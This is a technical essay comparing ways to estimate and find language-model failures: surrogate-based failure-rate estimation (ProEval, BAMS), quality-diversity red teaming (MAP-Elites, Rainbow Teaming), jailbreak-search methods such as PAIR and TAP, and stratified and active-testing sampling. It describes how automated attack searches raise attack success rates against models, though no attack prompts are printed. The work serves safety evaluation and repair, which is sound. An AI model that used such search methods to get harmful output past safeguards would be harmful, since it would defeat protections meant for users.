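The experiments in *ProEval* cover 16 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, the newest from late 2025, and nine datasets. Five of the datasets test reasoning and knowledge: school mathematics (GSM8K and SVAMP), yes-or-no questions that take several steps (StrategyQA), professional law (part of MMLU) and questions about images (GQA). In the other four (ToxicChat, Jigsaw, DICES and DIVE), the model judges whether a conversation, comment or generated image is safe, and a failure is a disagreement with the human label. *ProEval* therefore shows how well one can estimate a model's error rate as a judge of safety, but it doesn't test estimates of how often a model gives harmful answers under attack.

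The most detailed results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a budget of 1% of each dataset, or 7 to 20 answers. The comparison includes random sampling and four versions of active testing, an older approach that uses a simpler surrogate to make some questions more likely to be drawn, then corrects the estimate for the uneven draw. The table gives the average distance from the true failure rate in percentage points. For active testing, it shows the result from the best of the four versions on each dataset. This makes the approach look better than it would in practice, because an evaluator couldn't know in advance which version would do best.

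| Dataset | Random sampling | Best active testing | *ProEval*, other models' scores | *ProEval*, adjusted embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4.0 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| SVAMP | 6.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| StrategyQA | 6.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| MMLU (law) | 6.3 | 7.2 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| GQA | 5.2 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| ToxicChat | 6.4 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 9.9 |
| Jigsaw | 5.3 | 8.8 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| DICES | 10.0 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 25.3 |
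| DIVE | 10.8 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| Average | 6.7 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 7.3 |

When the method uses other models' scores on the same questions, it beats random sampling on all nine datasets, and by a wide margin on most. With adjusted embeddings, it beats random sampling on only four, and its average error is slightly higher than random sampling's. With unadjusted embeddings, the average error is higher still, at 10.6 points. I expect the score-based result to hold up in routine use, because the average error rises only slightly, to 1.9 points, when the tested model is new and has no past results.

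A developer that runs the same harmful requests on every new model has the records that the score-based kernel needs. If a red team writes new prompts for each release, it has only their text and must use the other kernel, and the evidence that the method works in that case is weak.

The experiments also test the kernel separately from the rule for choosing questions. Random sampling without the kernel has an average error of 6.7 points. Using the score-based kernel with randomly picked questions reduces the error to 2.7, and choosing the questions by the rule reduces it to 1.5, so most of the improvement comes from the kernel. On DICES and ToxicChat, random picks did very slightly better than chosen questions. Each figure for chosen questions comes from a single fixed sequence, so an error of 0.2 points may be partly luck.

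The model's own reasoning can help when judging is the bottleneck and computing time is plentiful. Blending each question's embedding with an embedding of the model's reasoning on it cut the error on ToxicChat from 12.5 points to 0.1, and lowered it on six of seven datasets, though only trivially on DICES. This method needs fewer verdicts but doesn't save computing time, since the model has to work through the untested questions too.

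### Eight to 65 times fewer samples

*ProEval* claims that its method needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples than random sampling and two versions of active testing to come within one percentage point of the true failure rate. The comparison is for Gemini 2.5 Flash on four datasets (Jigsaw, GSM8K, MMLU and GQA). With the score-based kernel, the method often came that close after one or two answers.

After one yes-or-no answer, the raw failure share is either 0% or 100%, so an estimate within a point of the truth at that stage comes almost entirely from the earlier models' results. Random sampling doesn't use those results, and if the failure rate is 10% it needs about 900 answers for a standard error of one point. The method does need fewer answers, but mostly because it reuses old test results, and an evaluator without such results can't expect the same reduction. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also a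 favourable case, because the models already tested included several others from Google. On StrategyQA, where the researchers repeated the test for all 16 models, the method generally beat random sampling too.

The count is the smallest number of answers that brings the error down to one point. In practice, an evaluator doesn't know the true rate and can't tell when that has happened, so the stated uncertainty has to be trustworthy. *ProEval* proves that its estimate is unbiased, but in a narrower sense than a random sample is. If the tested model comes from the same population as the earlier ones, the estimate equals, on average, the one an evaluator would get from the correct mean and kernel. The accompanying error bound is informative only when earlier models far outnumber test questions. A developer that scores thousands of training checkpoints might have enough, but the experiments had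 at most 15 earlier models and 700 to 2,000 questions. The evidence for the method is therefore its measured errors, and the method loses accuracy when the earlier models are unlike the new one.

### Runways

Engineers used surrogates to estimate failure rates well before anyone applied them to language models. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tested a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image, as part of the certification work for an autonomous cargo aircraft. A flight simulator generated each image from the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network failed if it missed the runway.

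Their Gaussian process predicts the log-odds of failure, which a formula then converts to a probability between 0 and 1. In each round, three acquisition rules pick one test each:

- The exploration rule picks the point where the surrogate is least certain.
- The boundary rule picks a point where the predicted probability of failure, f̂, is near one half. It does this by looking for a high value of f̂(1 − f̂), plus a small bonus for uncertainty.
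- The failure rule draws a random point from the predicted failure region, in proportion to how often such approaches occur in operation.

The first two rules also favour common approaches, but less with each round, so they eventually cover the whole space. At the end, the surrogate classifies each of 250,000 approaches on a grid as a failure or a success. The estimated failure rate is the share classified as failures, weighted by how often each approach occurs in operation.

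On a test problem with two separate failure regions and a known failure rate, Moss and colleagues ran each rule separately for 90 tests. The failure rule produced the most failures, in 71% of its tests, but its estimate of the failure rate was off by 22%. Exploration produced failures in only 4% of its tests, and its estimate was off by 4%. The boundary rule's estimate was off by 94%, because the rule tends to settle on the first failure region it finds. Combining all three rules gave the smallest error, 3.6%. With 999 tests, the combination came within 1% of the true rate on all three test problems. Estimates from evenly spread or random tests, using the same Gaussian process, were off by 17% to 58% on two of the problems and by 0.3% to 10% on the third.

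On the runway detector, 571 of the 999 tests (57%) were failures, while the estimated failure rate in operation was 0.58%. The first figure is an attack success rate and the second is a failure rate, and only the surrogate and the use distribution connect them. At that estimated rate, 999 random draws from the use distribution would have found about six failures. The detector's true rate is unknown, however, and the researchers stress that the result depends heavily on the assumed mix of runway approaches. The problem also had only two dimensions, while prompt embeddings have hundreds or thousands.

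### Driving segments

Waymo's simulations of its self-driving cars are closer to red teaming in scale. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024) aims to find new, likely failures and estimate their rate with the same tests. The researchers reduced each of 44,911 recorded driving segments to 12 numbers. They scored segments by the time to collision in simulated replays and set the threshold so that 1% of them, about 449, counted as near-accidents.

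BAMS chooses tests with a look-ahead level-set rule. Let p(x) be the surrogate's probability that segment x is a near-accident. The product p(x)(1 − p(x)) is the variance of that yes-or-no outcome, and it is highest when p(x) = 1/2. BAMS picks the tests expected to leave the lowest average of this product over all segments. The variance of an average can't exceed the average of the variances, so a low average guarantees a low variance for the estimated rate. The average also takes far less computation than the exact variance. Because it is taken over real driving, uncertainty about common situations counts for more than uncertainty about unusual ones.

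The method can also choose between a full simulation of 32 replays and a rough one of 5 replays, which takes 5/32 as much computation. It divides each test's expected benefit by the computation required, similar to the rule Kujala studied. A red team could choose between an expert's verdict and a cheap automated one in the same way.

After tests worth 50 full simulations, Sinha and colleagues ranked all the segments by p(x), and the top 2,246 contained 80% of the near-accidents. To estimate the rate, they used importance sampling. They drew a fresh sample of about 2,246 segments, favouring those with a high p(x), and weighted each result to account for how likely that segment had been to enter the sample. This gives an unbiased estimate even if the surrogate is wrong. The sample included 51% of the near-accidents, compared with 5% for random sampling. It included fewer than the top-ranked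 segments did because every segment needed some chance of selection.

The BAMS paper reports that the variance of the rate estimate was 15 times lower than with random sampling. That comparison seems too generous, because the random baseline gave segments random scores and sampled in proportion to them, which adds variance. An ordinary random sample of 2,246 segments, each with the same chance of selection, has a relative variance of 0.99/(2,246 × 0.01), or 0.044. This is about five times the 0.0085 for BAMS. A version that trained the surrogate on randomly chosen segments, also with both kinds of simulation, caught 46% of the near-accidents, so the surrogate again contributed more to finding them than the rule for choosing its training segments did.

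BAMS needs a graded score because a yes-or-no outcome gives the surrogate too little information. Time to collision shows how close a safe drive came to an accident. Some judges grade language models' answers on a five-point scale, which would serve the same purpose if the grades are accurate.

### Using each test twice

Waymo's procedure leaves the tests that train the surrogate out of the final estimate. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, consider this wasteful when each test takes a lot of resources, and use every test for both training and estimation. Their surrogate, a Gaussian process, estimates the probability of failure at each point, and they draw most of the next batch of tests from points that are both common in use and likely to fail. They draw a slowly shrinking share directly from the use distribution,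 so that they can still find failure regions the surrogate has missed.

Their estimate of the failure rate has two parts:

rate = (surrogate's predicted rate) + (weighted average of actual minus predicted failures)

The first part takes almost no compute because it needs only predictions. The second uses the real tests to correct the surrogate's mistakes. On an artificial function with a failure rate of about 0.2%, the estimate settled after roughly 100 tests. On another with a rate of about 0.009%, it settled after roughly 200. In a calculation of when a steel shaft fails under load, where the failure rate was near five in a million, fewer than 100 tests were enough.

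The correction can find errors only where the surrogate doesn't already reproduce the results. A Gaussian process without a noise term, which is the kind Renganathan and Booth describe, passes exactly through its training data. The correction is therefore zero at those points, so the accuracy in these examples must come largely from the surrogate itself. Smooth engineering formulas with two to five inputs are easy to learn. For a language model, it would be safer to hold back some probes from the fitting and use them for the correction, although this brings back some of the extra evaluations they wanted to avoid.

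The method also assumes continuous inputs, but text is discrete. An evaluator with a fixed pool of prompts can avoid this problem by giving each prompt its own known probability of selection, as Waymo did with its driving segments.

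## The case for searching for many different failures

The surrogate methods all choose among prompts, runway approaches or driving segments that somebody has already listed or reduced to a few numbers. They can't find a failure that lies outside that set. Many red teamers therefore look for as many different kinds of failure as they can, and accept that they won't know how common each kind is.

They argue that a varied set of failures is more useful for repair. A developer who finds a failure will usually train the model on examples of it, and fifty versions of one prompt add little to the first. They also argue that an evaluator can't write down a prior for a kind of failure they haven't imagined. The evaluator of the three-region chatbot could write down Beta(2,18) for region B because somebody had already thought of region B. The evaluator could add a region called "everything else",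 but a prior on its failure rate wouldn't help them choose which prompts to send.

A search for the probes that succeed most often builds on what has already worked, so it tends to return its first success many times. Shihab and Afrin (2026) describe this tendency in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, a study of models that grade reasoning steps. They add that a hand-written test suite covers only the failures its designer anticipated.

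### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity search avoids this problem by comparing each prompt only with others of the same kind. The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) presented in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* as a general method for problems such as robot design. An ordinary optimizer returns the fastest robot, while MAP-Elites returns the fastest robot for each combination of features the user chooses, such as height and weight.

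For a red team, the steps are as follows.

1. Choose two or more features of prompts, such as topic and language, and divide them into a grid.
2. Send some starting prompts to the model, have the judge score the answers for harm, and place each prompt in its cell.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and make an altered copy of its prompt. The original is called the parent and the alteration a mutation.
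4. Send the new prompt, score the answer, and work out which cell the prompt belongs in.
5. If that cell is empty, or its current prompt has a lower score, put the new prompt there. Otherwise discard it. Go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

The filled grid is called the archive. Suppose it already holds an English prompt about fraud with a harm score of 0.9, and the next mutation is a medical prompt in Portuguese that scores 0.4. MAP-Elites keeps the new prompt if the cell for medical prompts in Portuguese is empty, whereas an optimizer would discard it. If the next mutation is another English prompt about fraud and scores 0.85, MAP-Elites discards it, even though it scored much higher than the Portuguese prompt.

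A weak prompt may later become the parent of a strong one in another cell. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. They also warn that a cell can stay empty either because nothing fits it or because the search failed to produce something that does. An empty cell is therefore no evidence that the model is safe there.

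### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) applied the algorithm to language models in *Rainbow Teaming*. Their grid had ten categories of harm and ten styles of asking, for 100 cells. One language model wrote the mutations, and another compared the answers to the new prompt and to the cell's current prompt and picked the more harmful one. They used comparisons because a fixed scale has a top score, and once a prompt reaches it, no later prompt can score higher, even if the answer it gets is more harmful.

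They also changed the order of the steps so that their program chose the target cell first, favouring cells with weak prompts, and then asked for a mutation to fit it. This spends more of the budget on the weakest parts of the archive and removes the need to classify each new prompt, but the search never checks whether a prompt belongs in its cell.

After 2,000 rounds against two older models, Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, about 92% of the prompts in the archive produced unsafe answers. This attack success rate is not an estimate of how often users get harmful answers.

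The grid alone didn't guarantee variety, because small changes to one effective prompt can fill many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore discarded mutations that were too similar to their parents, about 24% of them. They measured variety by self-BLEU, the average overlap in wording between each prompt and the rest of the set, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Removing the filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised the overlap from 0.42 to 0.79.

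The team also tested the repair argument. They built 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them, and tested it on the other three. The success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, and scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge dropped by less than one percentage point. But the test prompts came from the same search against the unrepaired model as the training prompts. When the team ran a new search against the repaired model, the success rate was 39%, which is a better guide to how much the repair achieved.

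This comparison shows that training on the archive helped, but it doesn't show whether the archive's variety contributed. Shihab and Afrin examined that question while repairing a reasoning grader, and they credit the improvement to training on failures rather than to the archive's diversity. Their grader is very different from a chatbot, so the question remains open for chatbots. Even so, Samvelyan (2025) reports in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that the method was used to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

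A search that keeps the highest-scoring prompts will also keep prompts that the judge mistakenly scored too high, and it can find them more often than random probing would. In Rainbow Teaming's cybersecurity experiment, the automated judge counted every prompt in the archives as a success, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%, depending on the model.

### Mapping 625 cells with 15,000 queries

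In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used MAP-Elites to map where models fail. One axis of their grid was how indirectly a prompt makes its request, and the other was how much authority the user claims. A language model scored every prompt from 0 to 1 on both axes, and dividing each axis into 25 intervals gave 625 cells. Two judge models scored each answer for ten kinds of harm, and the highest of the ten became the prompt's score. A cell counted as failing if its prompt scored above 0.5.

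Each method had 15,000 queries per model, or 24 per cell. The other methods included random prompts and two methods, PAIR and TAP, in which an attacking model repeatedly revises a prompt until it works. PAIR follows a single line of revisions, while TAP explores a tree of them and drops the weak branches. The table shows the share of the grid each method filled and how many failing cells it found on two of the three models.

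| Method | Llama-3-8B, cells filled | Llama-3-8B, failing cells | GPT-OSS-20B, cells filled | GPT-OSS-20B, failing cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5.3% | 30 | 0.8% | 3 |
| TAP | 41.8% | 255 | 25.6% | 68 |
| PAIR | 61.4% | 291 | 63.2% | 73 |
| MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 370 | 36.3% | 146 |

(A fourth rival, GCG, is missing because its published numbers can't be right. They give 173 failing cells on Llama-3-8B but only 45 filled ones.)

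On Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites did best on both measures, though its lead over PAIR in coverage was tiny. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled more cells than MAP-Elites (395 versus 227), but fewer of them were failing (73 versus 146). Munshi and colleagues count this in favour of MAP-Elites, because a larger share of the cells it filled were failing.

For a developer who wants failures to repair, 146 is clearly better than 73, but the choice is less clear for someone who wants to know where the model behaves well. PAIR reached 322 cells without finding a failure in them and MAP-Elites only 81, although a few harmless answers don't prove that a cell is safe. Measuring coverage should also favor MAP-Elites, because half of the mutations in its runs deliberately moved a prompt along one of the grid's axes, while PAIR and TAP were built to make individual attacks succeed. It is therefore surprising that PAIR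 covered more of the grid.

On GPT-5-Mini, MAP-Elites filled 72% of the grid and no method found a failing cell. This favorable result depends on the failure threshold. The highest score was exactly 0.50, and the average in the MAP-Elites archive was 0.47. With a threshold of 0.4, at least 70% of the filled cells would have counted as failing.

The number of failing cells can also vary a lot between runs. In a smaller test with 3,000 queries and three runs per model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 85 failing cells, with a standard deviation of about 1, while Mistral Large 3 averaged 146, with a standard deviation of 77. If a developer compared two versions of a model with as much variation as Mistral Large 3, using only one archive for each version, they could easily mistake a chance difference for an improvement.

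### A Gaussian process that looks for failures

The search for failures and the use of surrogates met fairly early, in Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*. Their method, Bayesian red teaming, starts from a large pool of prompts. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far, using sentence embeddings, and predicts a harm score for every prompt it hasn't sent. It then picks the next prompt by expected improvement:

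EI(x) = E[ max( f(x) − f⁺, 0 ) ]

Here f(x) is the uncertain score of prompt x, and f⁺ is a reference score to beat. To keep the failures varied, the method subtracts a penalty from each score. The penalty is a weight λ times the self-BLEU of the failures found so far with the new prompt added. The method adjusts λ during the search to keep the overlap low.

The main experiment allowed 20,000 queries to BlenderBot-3B, an early chatbot, with a pool of a million machine-written prompts. Prompts chosen at random from the pool produced failures 0.8% of the time, or about 160 in total. Bayesian red teaming reached 10.3%, and a version that also edited the prompts reached 39.1%, or about 7,800 failures. The best competing method, a language model fine-tuned on prompts that had already worked, reached 12.0%, but it first needed the chatbot's answers to the entire pool. Its failures also overlapped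 more in wording than the editing version's, with a self-BLEU of 0.59 against 0.49.

This method uses the same kind of surrogate as Bayesian quadrature, but to search for different failures. In the earlier three-prompt example, the surrogate predicted 0.42 ± 0.14 for x₂ and 0.10 ± 0.20 for x₃ after the bad result on x₁, and Bayesian quadrature chose x₃. With a reference score of 0.3 and no penalty, a search for failures would choose x₂, because its expected improvement is 0.135, about eight times the 0.017 for x₃. If x₂ repeats so much of x₁'s wording that the penalty lowers its predicted score by 0.24, x₃ has the slightly higher expected improvement. The search would then choose x₃ as Bayesian quadrature did, but to avoid a repeat rather than to learn about the average.

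Expected improvement assigns zero to any result below the reference, however much we could learn from it about the failure rate. It also ignores the use distribution, so a prompt that nobody will ever type counts as much as one that thousands of people type every day. Of the percentages in the experiment, only the 0.8% from random choice estimates a failure rate, and it does so only for the machine-written pool.

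Later hybrids follow the same plan on a larger scale. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) built prompts from a public collection of harmful requests and tactics that allows more than eight trillion combinations. In each of 10,000 trials, a small neural network predicted a score for each of 500 random combinations and estimated the uncertainty of each prediction. The program treated each score and its uncertainty as a normal distribution, drew a random value from it, and used the combination with the highest draw. It therefore sometimes chose an uncertain combination over one with a higher predicted score. It never reused a combination that had succeeded.

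Against Llama-3-70B, random combination succeeded in 8.8% of trials. A version tuned to explore succeeded in 15.5%, and a version tuned to exploit what it had learned succeeded in 45.0%. The target model was the same, so the difference between the two tuned versions came from a setting that the search's designers chose.

### What counts as different

A search for different failures needs a measure of difference, and researchers don't agree on one. Self-BLEU compares only wording, so it scores two paraphrases of the same request as different. Distances between embeddings are meant to capture meaning. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, argue that safety teams care about which harm the model produced and what style of attack drew it out, and that both measures can miss this. They use a grid of 14 harms and 11 attack styles, and train several attacking models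 that each specialize in some of the styles. They report 28% better coverage of this grid than earlier methods. However, the training directly rewarded prompts for landing in the requested cell, so the attackers were trained on the same measure used to evaluate them.

A larger archive isn't necessarily more varied. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) changes Rainbow Teaming to keep every prompt that scores above a threshold, instead of one per cell. Against one model, this produced 10,418 different prompts instead of 100, with about the same diversity score. But the paper calculates that score on a version of the archive with one prompt per cell, because comparing all the prompts would have taken too much computing, so the score doesn't show how many of the 10,418 are near-copies of each other. The extra prompts may still be useful as training data, or for studying one cell closely.

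In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) used a program to group prompts by similarity instead of sorting them into a fixed grid. They tried two measures of similarity on the same 3,139 prompts, one based on embeddings and the other on whether a language model classified two prompts as implying each other. They put two prompts in the same group if the prompts were close neighbours or were linked by a chain of close neighbours.

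Grouping the prompts with embeddings produced 167 groups, and the largest held 14% of the grouped prompts. Grouping them with implication produced 10, and the largest held 96%, because chains of neighbours had joined prompts on unrelated topics. In a partly manual check, 1.7% of the grouped prompts were off-topic for their group with embeddings, compared with 81% with implication.

Shelar and Desell then ran ten searches with each measure, using 2,000 evaluations per search. The 50 best prompts had a median score of 0.80 under both measures, but the searches that used implication typically ended with only two groups. Among the highest-scoring prompts that these searches left ungrouped, 34 of 70 came from a single starting prompt. A team that looked only at the scores would have judged the two measures equally good. In every type of search, including those that used embeddings, the best prompts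 grew more alike over time, so sorting prompts into groups at best slowed the drift towards one failure.

### The grid as an unstated prior

Searching for diverse failures doesn't require probabilities, but whoever draws the grid has already made several judgments about failures. Those judgments are a kind of prior, though people who favour diversity often say that their approach needs none.

The choice of features determines which differences the archive can record. A grid of harms and styles has no axis for language. If a model gives a harmful answer to the same request in both Portuguese and Finnish, the two prompts fall in the same cell and the archive keeps only one. A developer might then fix the Portuguese failure and never learn about the Finnish one. The grid works like a very crude kernel for deciding what counts as a repeat, with a similarity of 1 for prompts in the same cell and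 0 for all others.

The count of failing cells also depends on how finely the grid is divided. Munshi and colleagues could report 370 failing cells because their grid had 625 cells. On a 10 by 10 grid, the same prompts could have filled at most 100. With fine divisions, two nearly identical prompts on either side of a line count as two failures. Munshi and colleagues also acknowledge that using only two dimensions loses information.

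Coverage also gives every cell the same weight. If the chatbot's three regions were the cells of a grid, region C would make up a third of the grid despite having only 0.1% of the traffic. If the designer then divided C into ten languages and left A and B whole, C would make up ten of the twelve cells, and a search could reach 83% coverage without sending any prompts from the regions that account for 99.9% of use. The team may want to weight C this heavily, since rare uses can hide serious failures. But that is a decision about importance, and an evaluator who wrote down the shares w_h would have had to make it explicitly.

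The argument about unimagined failures therefore also applies to grids, since nobody can define a cell for a kind of failure they haven't thought of. Shihab and Afrin concede that their grid may leave out whole families of attack, and they prove that the fraction of a grid covered doesn't limit how bad the worst uncovered cell can be. A search can still find an unexpected prompt inside a familiar cell, which a fixed list of prompts can't do.

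A bad grid wastes queries on repeats and hides distinctions, but it doesn't make the harmful answers in the archive any less real, and anyone can check them by sending the prompts again. A bad prior, by contrast, can distort an estimated failure rate without leaving any trace in the result. A team can test its grid by sorting the same prompts by other features, such as language or length, and seeing whether they still look varied. This takes no new queries if the team has saved every result, including the prompts that the search discarded.

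## The case for random sampling with known probabilities

Survey statisticians often hold beliefs about a population that may be wrong. They use those beliefs to decide where to sample, but not to calculate the estimate. An evaluator can do the same by drawing probes at random, recording the probability of each draw, and calculating the failure rate from only those probabilities and the judged answers. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the evaluator could have drawn equals the true rate. Poor beliefs make the estimate less precise, but they don't bias it.

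In simple random sampling, the most basic design, the evaluator draws every probe from the use distribution and reports the share that failed. With n probes, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true failure rate R) is √(R(1−R)/n).

Stratified sampling draws a set number of random probes, n_h, from each region. If k_h of them fail, the estimate of the overall rate and its variance are

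estimate = Σ w_h k_h / n_h

variance = Σ w_h² p_h(1−p_h) / n_h

The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator splits the budget, as long as every region gets at least one probe. To find the best split, consider what one more probe in region *h* would do. It reduces the variance by

w_h² p_h(1−p_h) / [n_h(n_h+1)]

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that always giving the next probe to the region with the largest reduction produces the best possible split at every budget. Once the counts are large, this evens out w_h² p_h(1−p_h)/n_h² across the regions, and taking the square root gives the rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934:

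n_h proportional to w_h √(p_h(1−p_h))

Neyman allocation therefore sends more probes to regions with a lot of traffic and to regions where the answers vary most.

### A thousand probes for the chatbot

Suppose that the true failure rates in the three-region chatbot are 1%, 10% and 50%, and that the evaluator has 1,000 probes.

| Region | w_h | p_h | √(p_h(1−p_h)) | Product with w_h | Probes | Standard error of p_h |
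|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.949 | 1% | 0.099 | 0.0944 | 859 | 0.3 points |
| B | 0.050 | 10% | 0.300 | 0.0150 | 136 | 2.6 points |
| C | 0.001 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.0005 | 5 | 22 points |

About 25 of these probes, or 2.5%, will fail, although the true overall rate is 1.5%. The sample rate is higher because B and C get more than their share of the probes, and the weights w_h correct for this.

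With simple random sampling, the standard error of the overall rate would be 0.38 percentage points. Neyman allocation reduces it to 0.35, which cuts the variance by about 18%. A simple random sample would need about 1,220 probes to match that. Fixing the number of probes in each region in proportion to traffic (949, 50 and 1) would cut the variance by 4%, and the rest of the reduction comes from moving 90 probes out of region A.

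This is a small gain for knowing all three rates in advance. One reason is that the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which narrows the differences between regions. Region C fails 50 times as often as A, but its answers have only five times the standard deviation. The other reason is that 63% of the chatbot's failures happen in A, because nearly all the traffic is there. Even if the evaluator knew the rates in B and C exactly and spent the whole budget on A, the standard error would still be 0.30 points.

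The gain can be much larger when the regions separate the prompts that fail from those that don't. If 95% of use had a failure rate of 0.01% and the other 5% had a rate of 20%, Neyman allocation would cut the variance by 91%. An evaluator who can draw such regions should stratify, but drawing them takes good knowledge of the model.

The allocation also leaves region C almost unmeasured, because it aims only to estimate R precisely. With five probes, the standard error of C's rate is 22 points, too large to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 70%. Morikawa and colleagues warn that optimizing a single average can leave too few samples for groups that matter for safety or fairness, and they recommend a minimum quota for each group. Here, reserving 100 probes for C reduces the standard error of its rate to 5 points and raises that of the overall rate only from 0.348 to 0.365.

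Planning errors also do little harm. Suppose the evaluator wrongly believes that A fails 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the true rate. The formula then assigns 659 probes to A, 330 to B and 11 to C. The standard error rises to 0.377 points, which is still slightly better than simple random sampling, and the estimate remains unbiased.

### Learning the split along the way

The formula depends on the failure rates, which the evaluator is trying to measure. Estimating them from a small pilot in each region can leave the region with the most traffic without any further probes. Ten pilot probes in region A, which has 95% of the traffic, have a 90% chance of finding no failures. The estimated rate is then zero, so the formula allocates no more probes there.

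Morikawa and colleagues compared ways of allocating probes on an artificial population of five groups, with error rates from 2% to 35%. A rule that treated the latest estimates as true had a mean squared error 5 to 79 times that of the ideal allocation. Splitting the budget equally gave an error at most 49% above the ideal, and their own method, TS-Neyman, stayed within about 15% of it. Before each probe, TS-Neyman draws a plausible variance for each group from a posterior, then picks the group where a probe would help most if the drawn variances were correct. Zymet and colleagues' search similarly drew random scores to choose its next prompt.

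They also replayed the methods on a real set of online comments, grouped by how confident a text classifier was about each. The classifier was wrong on 31% of comments in the least confident fifth and 2% in the most confident. With 2,000 labels, the ideal allocation gave 703 to the least confident group, TS-Neyman gave 695, and the plug-in rule gave 1,506. Equal allocation was at most 21% worse than the ideal at any budget. An evaluator without time for a more complex method would therefore lose little by splitting the budget equally between groups of equal size.

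TS-Neyman's score for a probe closely resembles the expected fall in the variance of R that a Bayesian evaluator would calculate, so the two methods would often place the next probe in the same region. They differ mainly in how they estimate R. The Bayesian estimate combines the prior with the results, while TS-Neyman uses its posterior only to allocate probes and estimates R with the ordinary stratified average. When the allocation depends on earlier results, that average is generally not exactly unbiased, but Morikawa and colleagues prove that it converges to the true value.

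### Weighting single prompts

An evaluator with a surrogate model can go further and give each prompt its own probability of selection, as Waymo did with its driving segments. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework for this. The evaluator starts with a pool of prompts, which must come from the use distribution for its average to represent use. The evaluator then draws prompts from the pool with probability proportional to the surrogate's predicted loss (how badly the tested model will do) and corrects for the unequal probabilities.

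Inverse weighting corrects for unequal chances of selection. A prompt that had twice the usual chance of selection counts half as much. If the pool contains N prompts and a prompt has probability q of being the next draw, its weight is 1/(Nq).

Consider a pool of 100 prompts, of which five fail. The surrogate flags ten prompts as suspect, and four of the failures are among them. The evaluator gives each suspect a 5% chance of being drawn and lets the other 90 share the remaining 50%. Suspects then have a weight of 0.2 and the others a weight of 1.8. About 21% of draws will fail, but the weighted average is

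4 × 0.05 × 0.2 + 1 × (0.5/90) × 1.8 = 0.05

which is the true rate. The variance per draw is half that of simple random sampling.

These weights are for an evaluator who may draw the same prompt twice. Nobody wants to pay for the same verdict again, and once drawn prompts leave the pool, the simple weights no longer give an unbiased estimate. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that do. Their levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, multiplies the *m*-th of M results by

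v_m = 1 + [(N−M)/(N−m)] · [ 1/((N−m+1) q_m) − 1 ]

and averages the products. Here q_m is the probability with which the evaluator drew that prompt from those still in the pool. If the draws are uniform, q_m is 1/(N−m+1), every weight is 1, and LURE is the ordinary average. The same happens if the evaluator tests the whole pool.

LURE is unbiased as long as every remaining prompt has some chance of selection at every draw. If a rule never draws certain prompts, the estimate is, on average, too low by exactly their contribution to the failure rate. Acquisition rules that always send the top-scoring probe, including expected information gain, have this problem. To fix it, Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking a prompt uniformly at random a small fraction of the time and following the rule otherwise.

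They also show that the ideal probabilities are proportional to the true losses. For yes-or-no failures, the evaluator would then draw only prompts that fail, and the first draw would give the exact rate. Using these probabilities would require already knowing which prompts fail, but the result explains why a good surrogate can reduce the variance so much.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's compute requirements enough to use it on large models. Earlier versions retrained the surrogate after every label. Theirs is a language model that is given a few labelled examples in its prompt and then kept fixed. It can also be much smaller than the tested model, and a surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a target with 70 billion.

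The main tests used Llama 2 models, which are now old, on four text-classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. Compared with uniform random sampling, active testing lowered the squared error of the estimates by 32% on average over budgets of up to 400 labels. The reduction was typically between 25% and 50%, and sometimes reached 80%. A 32% reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 18% smaller. The tests estimated average logarithmic loss, a graded score that penalizes confident mistakes, rather than a failure rate.

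The method failed in one case, when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided the testing of a 70-billion-parameter model on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 reviews on which the tested model had the highest loss and found that 75% were mislabeled. When they removed the high-loss reviews, the problem disappeared. This result should concern red teams, because their judges also make mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks a safe answer to an innocuous prompt as a failure, that mistake gets a large weight in the estimate.

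### Rare draws with huge weights

Suppose the surrogate is much more confident about the pool of 100 prompts, so the evaluator gives the ten suspected prompts 99% of the sampling probability and the other 90 share 1%. The estimate is still unbiased, but the weight of each unsuspected prompt rises from 1.8 to 90.

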